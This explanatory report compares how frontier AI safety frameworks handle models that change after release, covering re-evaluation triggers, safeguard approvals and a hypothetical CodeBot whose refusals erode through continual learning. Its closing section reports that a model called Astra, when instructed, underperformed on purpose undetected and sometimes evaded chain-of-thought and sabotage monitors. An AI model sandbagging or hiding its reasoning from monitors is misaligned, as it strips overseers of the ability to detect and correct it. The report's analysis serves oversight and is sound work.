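# AI Safety Frameworks and Models That Change After Release

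## What is a model version, and why do safety frameworks depend on it?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on how they will test those models for severe risks and contain the risks they find. These policies, called safety frameworks here, include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The threats that came up most often were help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

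Most frameworks follow the same steps. The developer tests a model and compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger protection. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring for misuse, or guarding the model against theft. If senior staff then judge the remaining risk acceptable, the company releases the model to the public or to its own staff. For a public release, it usually also publishes a system card, a document that reports test results, known risks and safeguards. METR found safeguards on deployment in all twelve policies, but capability thresholds in only nine.

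METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses biological weapons to show how test results could determine which safeguards a developer needs. Suppose tests show that a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols. The developer would then need to prevent anyone, including its own employees, from getting that help. It would also need security good enough to prevent anyone from stealing the model and running it without the restrictions. If the developer could not enforce the restrictions, it would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If its security were inadequate, it would have to secure the model as best it could and build no more models like it until its security was good enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the company's current threshold in this area at a model that can "significantly help individuals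 or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards Anthropic promises at that level include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous material, and bounties for people who find ways around them.

Anthropic (2023) announced the first safety framework on 19 September 2023, and METR, then called ARC Evals, published its general account of the idea a week later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, including five times in 2026. The largest revision, in February 2026, separated what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry and will not promise to do alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability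 Scaling*, a reply to the British government, described the core of the original policy as a promise to pause scaling, or to delay the deployment of "new models", whenever its safety procedures fell behind. METR used "scaling" more broadly, to include better tools, better prompting and further training of an existing model. The two founding accounts therefore already differed in emphasis on whether to watch for new models or for any gain in what a model can do.

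### Weights, checkpoints and versions

A language model turns an input into an output through a very long series of arithmetic operations. Numbers called weights determine the result. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the output by some measure. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

Models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an internet-sized collection, which gives it most of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, often through reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of response that score well with human or automated judges. Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* adds an occasional middle stage between the two, and sometimes a final round of fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrower set of data. Refusals of dangerous requests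 come largely from post-training, but they depend on the same weights as the model's abilities, so further training can alter both at once.

A version is whatever a developer names and treats as one thing. That may be a checkpoint alone or a checkpoint together with its prompt, tools and safeguards, and safety frameworks differ on which. Companies' technical naming rules also differ, so similar-looking names can carry different guarantees about whether the model will change. Programmers who build on a model send its name with every request. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to never changing the weights behind a model ID, and new weights get a new ID. Older Anthropic models also have short aliases that can move from one checkpoint to the next. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes a name that, by design, points to whichever fast model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI tells programmers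 to expect the checkpoint behind it to be replaced regularly.

### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) reduces the life of a present-day model to four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means that the developer stops changing the weights, and the value of the test results depends on it. Suppose a government institute tests a model and reports what it can do, and the developer then puts the model into service. The report describes the model people use only because the weights are the same as when the institute tested it. Conversations with users don't change them. If the developer wants an improvement, it trains a new checkpoint away from users, tests it, and swaps it in.

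The Initiative illustrates this with an invented coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and explains why. It gives limited help, with warnings, when asked to exploit known security holes. By default, it writes code that follows standard security guidelines. If the weights stay frozen and nothing around them changes, these findings hold until a new version replaces it, whether in a week or a year.

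In practice, the tested model may not be identical to the released one. In the framework text that METR quotes, OpenAI aims to test for dangerous abilities on a model that hardly ever refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do, and it allows that this may require a separate variant. Google DeepMind may test several candidates for a version. The developer is then judging the released model by tests on a closely related one, and freezing the released model at least keeps the two from diverging further. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw ability out of the same weights, so even a frozen model can later show abilities that its test report missed.

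### Four kinds of change

Suppose CodeBot has passed its tests and is in use. Its developer can change it in four ways, and these changes affect the three findings differently.

The tidiest kind of change is a newly named version. The developer collects feedback, trains CodeBot 2, tests it, publishes a system card and invites customers to switch. The earlier findings still apply to CodeBot, and CodeBot 2 has its own. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes such a release, with a new name, a safety assessment that compares the model with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and a new system card. But a new name does not prove that the weights are new. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, o3-pro, released in June 2025, was the existing o3 model with more time to think, and OpenAI referred readers to o3's system card for the safety details.

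A quiet replacement changes the checkpoint but keeps the name, whether or not the developer announces the change. CodeBot's developer fine-tunes it to give shorter answers and releases the result under the same name, so customers get different weights without changing anything on their side. The findings on malware and security holes now describe a checkpoint that nobody is running. They may well still hold, since a change of style need not affect them, but that is a guess until someone tests the new checkpoint. OpenAI listed a replacement behind its moving chat name in its public change log on 7 October 2026. *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026), a Digital Matters guide for website owners, reports that Google, which also has moving names, promises two weeks' notice by email before a change behind one of them that could break customers' software. The guide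 also found that OpenAI's pages for its GPT-6 models give a single name for each and do not specify whether the model behind it can change.

The developer can also leave the weights alone and change what surrounds them. It might rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), give CodeBot a memory of past projects, loosen a filter, or let CodeBot run the code it writes. The test report then describes the right weights, but not the setting they now run in. Limited help with security holes is a different risk once CodeBot can do more than print text and can try an attack on a live network, see why it failed and try again. Changes of this kind are routine. Anthropic publishes a log of revisions to the prompts in its apps, *System Prompts*. It also warns programmers that its safety classifiers, request routing and response sampling can change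 while a model ID and its weights do not, and that they may notice small differences in behaviour as a result.

From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a developer has quietly replaced a model's weights or changed something around them, such as its instructions. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 to make its answers easier to read, the announcement described the effect on users but did not indicate whether the change came from new weights or new instructions.

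The last kind is learning in service, which researchers usually call continual or online learning. The weights are never frozen. They shift a little each time a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects one of CodeBot's suggestions, and the developer doesn't stop to test a new version before swapping it in. The institute tested M, but users get a series of successors that nobody has tested. The accumulated difference between the model in use and the tested version is its drift. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how drift could invalidate CodeBot's test results without any attacker. As security researchers discuss real vulnerabilities with CodeBot, it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users respond to a refusal by explaining, often truthfully, that they are security professionals. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it learns that giving way under pressure tends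 to go well, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less.

Learning that changes the weights differs from memory in what the developer can undo, even though in both cases the assistant seems to know more about the user than it did last month. If CodeBot retrieves a harmful document from its memory, the developer can delete the document. If CodeBot has learned the same material into its weights, the developer would have to edit the weights to remove it, and the Initiative points out that nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

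Learning after release would make models more useful. A frozen CodeBot that finished training in January has no information about a software library released in March, and it will repeat a mistake that the same team has corrected a hundred times. Developers can partly make up for this with methods such as retraining, document retrieval and written memory, but Chan argues that most of these do not build up knowledge cumulatively as real learning would. In January 2026 the Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the most capable models and was still some way off. Chan describes a hypothetical case in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which learns about the company's business and updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 new sets of weights a day. The models would change too fast to test by present methods, and "the model" would no longer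 refer to a single set of weights.

Many possible update schedules fall between a frozen model and one that learns with every conversation. For example, a developer could train on the day's feedback and release a new checkpoint every few hours. This is technically still a series of unannounced replacements, because each checkpoint is fixed and could in principle be tested. But if the tests take several days, newer checkpoints will replace the tested one before the results are ready, leaving the developer in much the same position as with a model that never stops learning.

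### What hangs on the release

Safety controls are still tied to release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic, the company he runs, as a long-standing advocate of compulsory risk assessment for "commercially released models". On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. A measure tied to release clearly applies to CodeBot 2. It applies much less clearly to the CodeBot already in service, even if a year of small updates made it as capable as CodeBot 2 would have been.

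The same doubt applies to the developer's other duties, which may include testing, safeguards, internal approval and a system card. Many of these fall due when a particular version is released. A newly named version normally triggers them. A quiet replacement does so only if the rule counts a new checkpoint as a new model, and a change to the model's surroundings does so only if the rule covers more than the weights. A model that learns while in service may never produce an event that triggers them. Each duty therefore needs to be checked against all four kinds of change.

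## Which events make a developer test a model again?

A full round of tests for dangerous capabilities can take weeks, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to repeat it after every change to a model. Their safety frameworks instead contain re-evaluation triggers, which are conditions that require the developer to test again. For many of these triggers, the developer compares the current model with an earlier one, called the baseline, and runs the full tests only if the two differ enough.

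Suppose the developer of CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant, tests it on 1 January and then uses feedback from users to improve it every four hours, without changing its name. By 1 July it has gone through about 1,100 checkpoints. Whether any clause would require the developer to test it again depends on which company's framework applies and, in Anthropic's case, on which edition.

### Measuring the change

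Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, set out two stages of testing. Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment, on new and existing models as needed, to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. If it was, Anthropic ran a comprehensive assessment, aiming to finish it and reach a decision within about a month. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary.

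A model counted as notably more capable if it met either of two conditions. One was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which expresses a gain in performance as the extra computing that would have produced it. Suppose Anthropic trained the baseline with an amount of computing C and would have needed a larger amount C′ for it to match the new model's score on the relevant tasks. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of C′/C, and the comprehensive assessment became due once that factor reached 4. Doubling the computing and making the training method twice as efficient would be enough, so a model could reach the threshold without four times as much hardware.

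This measure suits a newly trained model better than an updated one. Anthropic defined it for pretrained models, planned to track it during pretraining, and called the method an open research question. Many of the changes to a model after release come from fine-tuning, better prompting or better tools, and Anthropic had no metric for those.

Under the other condition, Anthropic had to carry out a comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's capabilities had accumulated. These methods included scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) and better prompting. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could order an assessment earlier.

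This is the clause that works for CodeBot, because it doesn't require a release, a new name or a finished version. After the tests on 1 January, the next are due around 1 July, even if CodeBot has had no release and no single update made a visible difference. The clause is crude because it treats six months of light adjustments the same as six months of intensive reinforcement learning. A model could also change a great deal in the second month and not get a full assessment until the sixth, unless the preliminary tests caught the change.

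Anthropic also tried to keep each test result valid until the next round. Evaluators had to consider improvements that a moderately resourced group could make after the tests, because customers might fine-tune the model and thieves might steal it. They also had to forecast how further training would change the results before the next comprehensive assessment. If a model fell just short of a threshold, the officer could hold further training below the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. The forecasts were informal, and Anthropic described estimating the future effects as very difficult, so nobody could say with much confidence how much margin to leave for later change.

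Anthropic doubled the interval from three months to six in October 2024, explaining that the shorter cycle had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its most recent evaluations at that time had finished three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. The missing techniques matter more than the delay, because a test that fails to draw out an ability can miss a danger. Anthropic did not show that the short interval caused the omissions, but with a fixed number of evaluators, more rounds of testing leave less time for each.

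### From triggers to a schedule

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped both numerical conditions. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The policy states that these reports will not accompany each new model. Each report describes the company's models and activities as of a coverage date, at most 30 days before publication, and must cover every model in public use on that date.

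A model that only staff use is also in scope if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report, either from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from the automation of research, especially AI research. The misalignment risk is that a widely trusted model might carry out sabotage. Any internal model that the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research is in scope automatically.

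The report has to give the results of capability and behaviour tests for each model in scope. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, as long as it justifies the grouping. Under such a provision, CodeBot's developer could describe 1,100 checkpoints as one group and test only a few. The report's conclusions about the rest would then depend on the argument that they are similar to the ones tested.

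Two further triggers apply between reports. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines to be "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Neither clause sets a numerical threshold like the old fourfold increase or specifies how the company should compare the models.

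The public clause applies when Anthropic deploys a model, whereas the internal one applies when the company has such a model in use, and the 30 days start when it concludes that it does. An internal CodeBot that gradually became able to do research unaided could therefore trigger the internal clause without any new deployment. A public CodeBot that improved by the same amount would trigger the public clause only if Anthropic counted an update to a model already in service as a deployment. This difference has become more important since Eadicicco reported Anthropic's pause in general releases, because a strong new model that stays inside the company can trigger only the internal clause.

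Anthropic moved its fullest assessment off the release cycle partly because of the earlier trouble with rushed tests. Another reason is that a Risk Report has to explain how capabilities, threats and safeguards combine across the company's models, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The answer can change without a release, such as when a safeguard fails or staff begin to rely on a model for research. In its notes on the July revision, Anthropic also wrote that it wants these reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months. Because of the coverage date, it does not have to include very recent changes at short notice.

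These are good reasons for writing a long report less often, but they don't explain why Anthropic should have no low-effort numerical check between reports. The old preliminary assessment was such a check and used automated tests. Version 3.4 has no equivalent.

The longer cycle can also delay reporting on a new model. If Anthropic deploys a modestly improved model the day after one report's coverage date, that model first appears in the next report, which may come out about seven months later (six months between reports plus the 30 days). A system card may describe the model much sooner, but an unannounced replacement under the same name may not get one.

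The baseline for comparison has also changed. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company compared a newly deployed public model with the models in the most recent Risk Report. By version 3.4, it compared the new model with every model whose relevant risks it had analysed publicly, in a Risk Report, a system card or another document. This avoids duplicate work when a system card has just covered a very similar model. It also lets the baseline move forward between Risk Reports, which matters when many small improvements follow one another.

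Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates how the grouping works in practice. It analyses the sabotage risk from Mythos 5 and a model identified only as Model 2 at length, and covers other models in a separate section of about a page. Anthropic lists as one limitation of that analysis that relevant capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. If that happened between two coverage dates, the company would have to notice it by some other means before either off-cycle trigger could apply.

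Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment in a Risk Report is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also oversees the company, must approve the report too if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

### New and updated deployments

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "any new or updated deployment" that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report (an internal document on the protections around a deployment) addresses the risks at that threshold. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new edition was coming, but on 1 September OpenAI was still classifying models under the framework's existing levels.

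Each kind of danger has two such levels. At High, a model significantly increases an existing risk, and at Critical it creates a new kind of threat. Suppose CodeBot is already at High for cyberattacks and has approved safeguards for that level. An update that makes it better at hacking but leaves it well short of Critical does not reach a new threshold. Under the general rule it may need no new assessment, because OpenAI matches safeguards to the level rather than the exact score. This avoids needless assessments, provided that the safeguards work across the whole range between High and Critical.

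The framework gives four examples of what the rule covers:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally;
- any agentic system, meaning one that acts with some independence, that substantially extends what AI can do, including significant agents that only staff use;
- any significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the change means that the existing reports no longer reasonably apply;
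- incremental updates, or distilled models, with unexpectedly significant increases in capability.

The third example covers changes that leave the weights alone. OpenAI mentions letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights, and adding significant new features. The clause clearly could apply if CodeBot's developer lets it run the code it writes. Anthropic's current clauses are less clear because they compare models and do not mention new tools or permissions. Its older policy did count better scaffolding towards the six months.

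The fourth example, an incremental update that brings an unexpectedly large gain, is the closest to the CodeBot that changes every four hours. Such an update is covered, but the developer may not discover the gain until it tests. OpenAI can check quickly with automated tests it calls "scalable evaluations", which it adopted partly because better training for reasoning allowed it to release improved models more often. It promises to run them on every covered model, but not on every update to find out whether the update is covered. It may well do so anyway. If it doesn't, it has to decide whether an update is covered based on forecasts, user reports and engineers' impressions.

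A footnote narrows the duty further. A model that OpenAI derives from one it has judged to be below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. The footnote covers fine-tuning, distillation and quantisation. Distillation trains a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another, and quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run.

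The presumption is easier to defend for quantisation, which tends to reduce a model's ability slightly, than for fine-tuning, which is often meant to add ability. A CodeBot that trains on each day's feedback is a long series of fine-tuned models, and the footnote leaves unclear whether the original finding can carry over from a version that was never tested to the next one. The presumption also doesn't apply to a model derived from one already at High, so it doesn't cover cyber risk in OpenAI's most capable recent line.

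A model covered by the framework goes through the scalable evaluations before deployment, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, can then find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or recommend a "deep dive", such as expert attempts to misuse the model or a laboratory study. The group also settles unclear cases about whether the framework covers a model. It sends its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership for a decision. OpenAI promises to follow advances in drawing out models' capabilities and to reassess its evaluations "as needed". Unlike Anthropic's older policy, which had a six-month limit, it sets no deadline for repeating the evaluations on a model already in service.

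OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, goes somewhat further. Under it, OpenAI may assess risks throughout a model's life, including after deployment, and may draw on monitoring and serious incidents. OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Such a condition could trigger retesting of a model that never stops changing. For example, CodeBot's developer might write that its justification fails if the assistant begins to help with more than a certain share of requests to exploit security holes. The value of these conditions depends on how specific they are and whether the company retests when one of them occurs.

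Under version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before a model's first external deployment. A later version needs a further assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The wording of these criteria is similar to that of European rules. Under this framework, CodeBot's developer would have to judge each update against the criteria, or decide when a series of updates had become a later version.

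### Triggers that come before release

Release is a late stage at which to discover that a model is dangerous, especially if staff have been using it for months. OpenAI's framework therefore allows for earlier tests. If OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it selects a suitable checkpoint and applies the framework to it.

OpenAI ran more tests on Astra, a model it had not yet released, after early results showed large advances in coding and hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported these results from internal tests over the previous few days. The night before, the company had concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability. On 1 September, after the further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold, the first that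 OpenAI had placed at that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without step-by-step human direction.

The early tests worked as intended and gave a warning before release, but the firm classification came 25 days later. At one checkpoint every four hours, CodeBot would have changed 150 times in that period. OpenAI's case was easier because it could withhold Astra while it gathered evidence. A developer whose users already depend on a changing model has to decide what those users should use in the meantime.

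In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but according to Constantin's report, the rewriting began only after Astra had come close to that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day as that report, cited the evidence about Astra and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as signs of growing risk.

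OpenAI has since proposed a trigger based only on training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is acceptably safe. The company was still working on a framework to codify the practice. The word "continuing" matters because a rule that applied only at the start of a run would apply just once to a model that keeps learning after release. A condition for continuing can apply repeatedly, if the developer decides how often to stop and check.

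Google DeepMind checks a model after each completed post-training run. This timing makes sense for present models, because post-training can add abilities and change what a model refuses, and the check happens whether or not the company plans a release. Under this rule, CodeBot's developer would check the model six times a day if it counted each four-hour update as a completed run, but would never have to check it if it counted the whole process as a single run that is still going on.

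### Thresholds that belong to no single model

Some capability thresholds are not tied to a particular model version. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For the second condition, the company must observe or expect progress at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly be a substantial part of the cause.

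"Double" here means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold advance overall. Because these gains multiply, two such years in one would bring an 81-fold advance. OpenAI similarly says a model can reach its Critical level of self-improvement by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months.

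Anthropic reached its threshold in this way in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing of 10 November, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card assesses a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

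This kind of threshold works well for models that change constantly, because it depends on the pace of progress rather than the state of one set of weights. It is harder to connect to other duties. For example, Anthropic must obtain an outside review whenever a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold for automated research. If the company crosses that threshold because of its rate of progress, the definition does not specify which of its models, if any, has crossed it.

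### The triggers side by side

The table lists the main clauses. "Baseline" includes cases where the developer compares a model with a fixed level of ability or a document rather than an earlier model.

| Framework | What the developer assesses | Triggering event | Baseline | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (until February 2026) | A new or existing model | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation | The last model to have a comprehensive assessment | The Responsible Scaling Officer can order one early; the chief executive and the officer judge the result | Ideally about a month |
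| Anthropic, version 3.4: Risk Report | All public models and some internal ones | The calendar | None for public models; models in an earlier Risk Report for internal ones | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Every three to six months |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: public models between reports | One public model | Deployment of a significantly more capable model | All models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed | Anthropic; the clause names no officer | On deployment, with no number of days |
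| Anthropic, version 3.4: internal models between reports | One internal model | A determination that its risks are significantly greater | All models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed | Anthropic; the clause names no officer | 30 days from the determination |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: deployment | A new or updated deployment | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Capability thresholds and existing reports | The Safety Advisory Group in unclear cases | Before deployment |
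| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: development | A checkpoint in development | A forecast of severe risk before external deployment | Capability thresholds | The Safety Advisory Group in unclear cases | None given |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | A new model, a later version, or the result of post-training | First external deployment; new capabilities or materially better performance; the end of a post-training run | The earlier version, where the model is a later one | Google DeepMind | Before the first external deployment |

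In every row, the developer itself judges whether the trigger applies. Words such as "significantly", "plausible" and "materially" give it wide discretion, and only Anthropic's retired policy had a figure that an outsider could have disputed. Fixed figures also have problems, as the difficulty of measuring effective compute showed. But a company that updates a model every four hours makes these judgements far more often than one that releases a model twice a year, and has far less time for each.

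### How far the clauses presuppose a fixed version

The testing clauses in these safety frameworks were written with updates to released models in mind. Anthropic's older policy covered existing models as well as new ones. OpenAI's framework explicitly includes updated deployments, and Google DeepMind's has a separate test for later versions.

Most of the clauses assume that a model changes in separate steps. Google DeepMind's full assessment depends on a first deployment, and its other checks depend on a later version or a completed run. Anthropic's public trigger between reports also depends on a deployment, and OpenAI's process requires a point before deployment when evaluators can do their work. All of these fit CodeBot 2, a new model with a new name. They can also fit a quiet replacement if the developer recognises that the new checkpoint may be significantly more capable. If CodeBot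 learns from each conversation, none of these events happens unless the developer creates it.

The developer could try to solve this by treating every change in the weights as an "updated deployment" under OpenAI's rule. It would then have to ask, six times a day for CodeBot and far more often for a model that learns continuously, whether the change had a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold. The answer would be no for nearly every update taken alone, so the developer could follow the rule and still never run a test, unless it also considered the accumulated change since the last test.

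A few clauses avoid this difficulty because they apply even when there is no new version. They include Anthropic's schedule of Risk Reports, the thresholds that concern the pace of research, and Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models, which applies once the company has noticed the added risk. Of these, only the Risk Reports require public models to be assessed again at regular intervals, and they apply to only one of the three companies. Anthropic has dropped the clause that suited CodeBot best, its six-month rule, which also didn't depend on a new version and set a fixed limit on how much tuning could build up before a comprehensive test.

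Even when tests follow a fixed schedule, evaluators need a version of the model that doesn't change during testing. They can save a checkpoint and test that, and in practice a coverage date refers to such a checkpoint. If the tests take a month, the tested version of CodeBot is about 180 updates old by the time they finish, and the developer has to show that the findings still apply to the version in use.

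## Do safeguard approvals and system cards expire when the model changes?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough before a deployment, and neither company's framework sets an expiry date for that judgement. Anthropic reviews its safeguards again in each Risk Report. If a model changes after an approval, how far the approval still applies depends largely on where the safeguards are. An update may alter a trained habit of refusing, because that habit is part of the weights, while an identity check works the same way with any model.

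### How a developer approves its safeguards

OpenAI starts with the ways severe harm could occur in the proposed deployment. For each one, staff choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a pass mark. If CodeBot's developer followed this procedure, one route to harm would be a criminal asking for working attack code. The developer might respond with refusal training that has to withstand 90% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), a classifier that has to catch most of the requests that get through, and bans for repeat offenders.

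Staff put all this into a Safeguards Report, along with the risk that remains and any weaknesses in the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group weighs the report against the model's measured capabilities and what other companies' models already make possible. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited deployment. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group, and the board can reverse the decision.

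Each report covers one deployment, but OpenAI thinks most deployments may need few safeguards or stress tests beyond those already in place. Relying on existing safeguards and tests is sensible for an identity check. With refusal training, however, only the training method carries over, and it has to work again on each new set of weights.

Besides the rule on changed deployments described earlier, the framework treats reasonable evidence that the safeguards are not working as expected as a reason to reopen an approval. OpenAI then checks the evidence and reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient, but this depends on someone noticing the failure first. OpenAI is stricter about its ordinary software. For models at the High level, its security rules require staff to authorise, document, test and approve every modification to "systems, applications, and infrastructure", and to keep a way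 to undo it. The rule does not mention a model's weights, though a broad reading of "systems" might include them.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff develop and test safeguards, then write a residual risk assessment, which estimates the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If the model has reached a critical capability level (a threshold at which severe harm becomes possible), they add a safety case. An internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases the model to outside users. For risks from misalignment and automated AI research, the same rule applies to high-risk uses inside the company.

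Google DeepMind expects some of these judgements to change. Its assessors can consider how a model's capabilities might improve after the assessment. The company may also revise the safety case based on monitoring after release, and a material revision goes back to the governance body. CodeBot could therefore be reviewed again if its developer chose to send it back.

However, the company's rule for reassessing later versions is triggered by gains in capability. If fine-tuning made CodeBot more likely to help criminals but no more capable, the rule would not apply, and the developer would have to discover the problem through monitoring or further tests of its safeguards. It is also unclear how often the governance body has to review the model. Google DeepMind treats checkpoints as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same original training run, but it also uses "model"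 for a single checkpoint or version. Under the broader definition, an approval in January covers every CodeBot checkpoint up to July, while under the narrower one, the governance body would have to meet six times a day to review each new checkpoint.

Google DeepMind handles misalignment somewhat better. Once a model is so stealthy and aware of its situation that the company cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control, the company reassesses the risk periodically, though it does not specify how often.

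Anthropic promises to keep its practice in line with the safeguards described in its Risk Reports, or else to track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in a later Risk Report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Anthropic can therefore replace a weak classifier as soon as it finds a better one, but the public may not learn of a weakened safeguard until months later.

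A practice can stay the same while its results get worse. The statement "We train CodeBot to refuse requests for attack code" could be true of all 1,100 checkpoints, including any that had mostly stopped refusing. Anthropic is partly protected against this because each Risk Report must discuss how effective the safeguards are for every model in scope. Between reports, a developer could do exactly what it promised and not notice that the safeguard had weakened.

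### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

The table sorts the main safeguards by what a change of weights does to them.

| Safeguard | Where it is | After a change of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, account bans, limits on who gets access | Outside | Work as before, though a stronger model may call for tighter limits |
| Protection of the weights from theft | Outside | Carries over if the new checkpoint stays on the same protected systems |
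| Limits on tools and network access | Outside | Still apply, but a more capable model may find a way round them |
| Classifiers that read requests and answers | Outside | Keep running, but may face answers unlike those in their tests |
| Monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activity | Outside, but they depend on what the weights produce | May miss things they used to catch |
| Refusal training, alignment training, removal of dangerous knowledge | Inside | Need new tests |

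Safeguards outside the weights can protect a series of checkpoints. When OpenAI could not rule out in August that Astra had reached its Critical level, it isolated the environments where staff tested the model, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of its weights. It also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. None of these measures depended on which checkpoint a researcher was using.

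Some monitors are harder to classify as part of the model or separate from it. OpenAI uses activation classifiers, which inspect a model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text. These classifiers are separate programs, but they look for patterns that the model's weights create, and a pattern may mean something different after an update. Other monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

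A new model can weaken the chain-of-thought monitors even if nobody changes them, because they depend on the model to write down what it is doing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These tests measured what Astra could do on request, and OpenAI found it less inclined than Sol to break restrictions.

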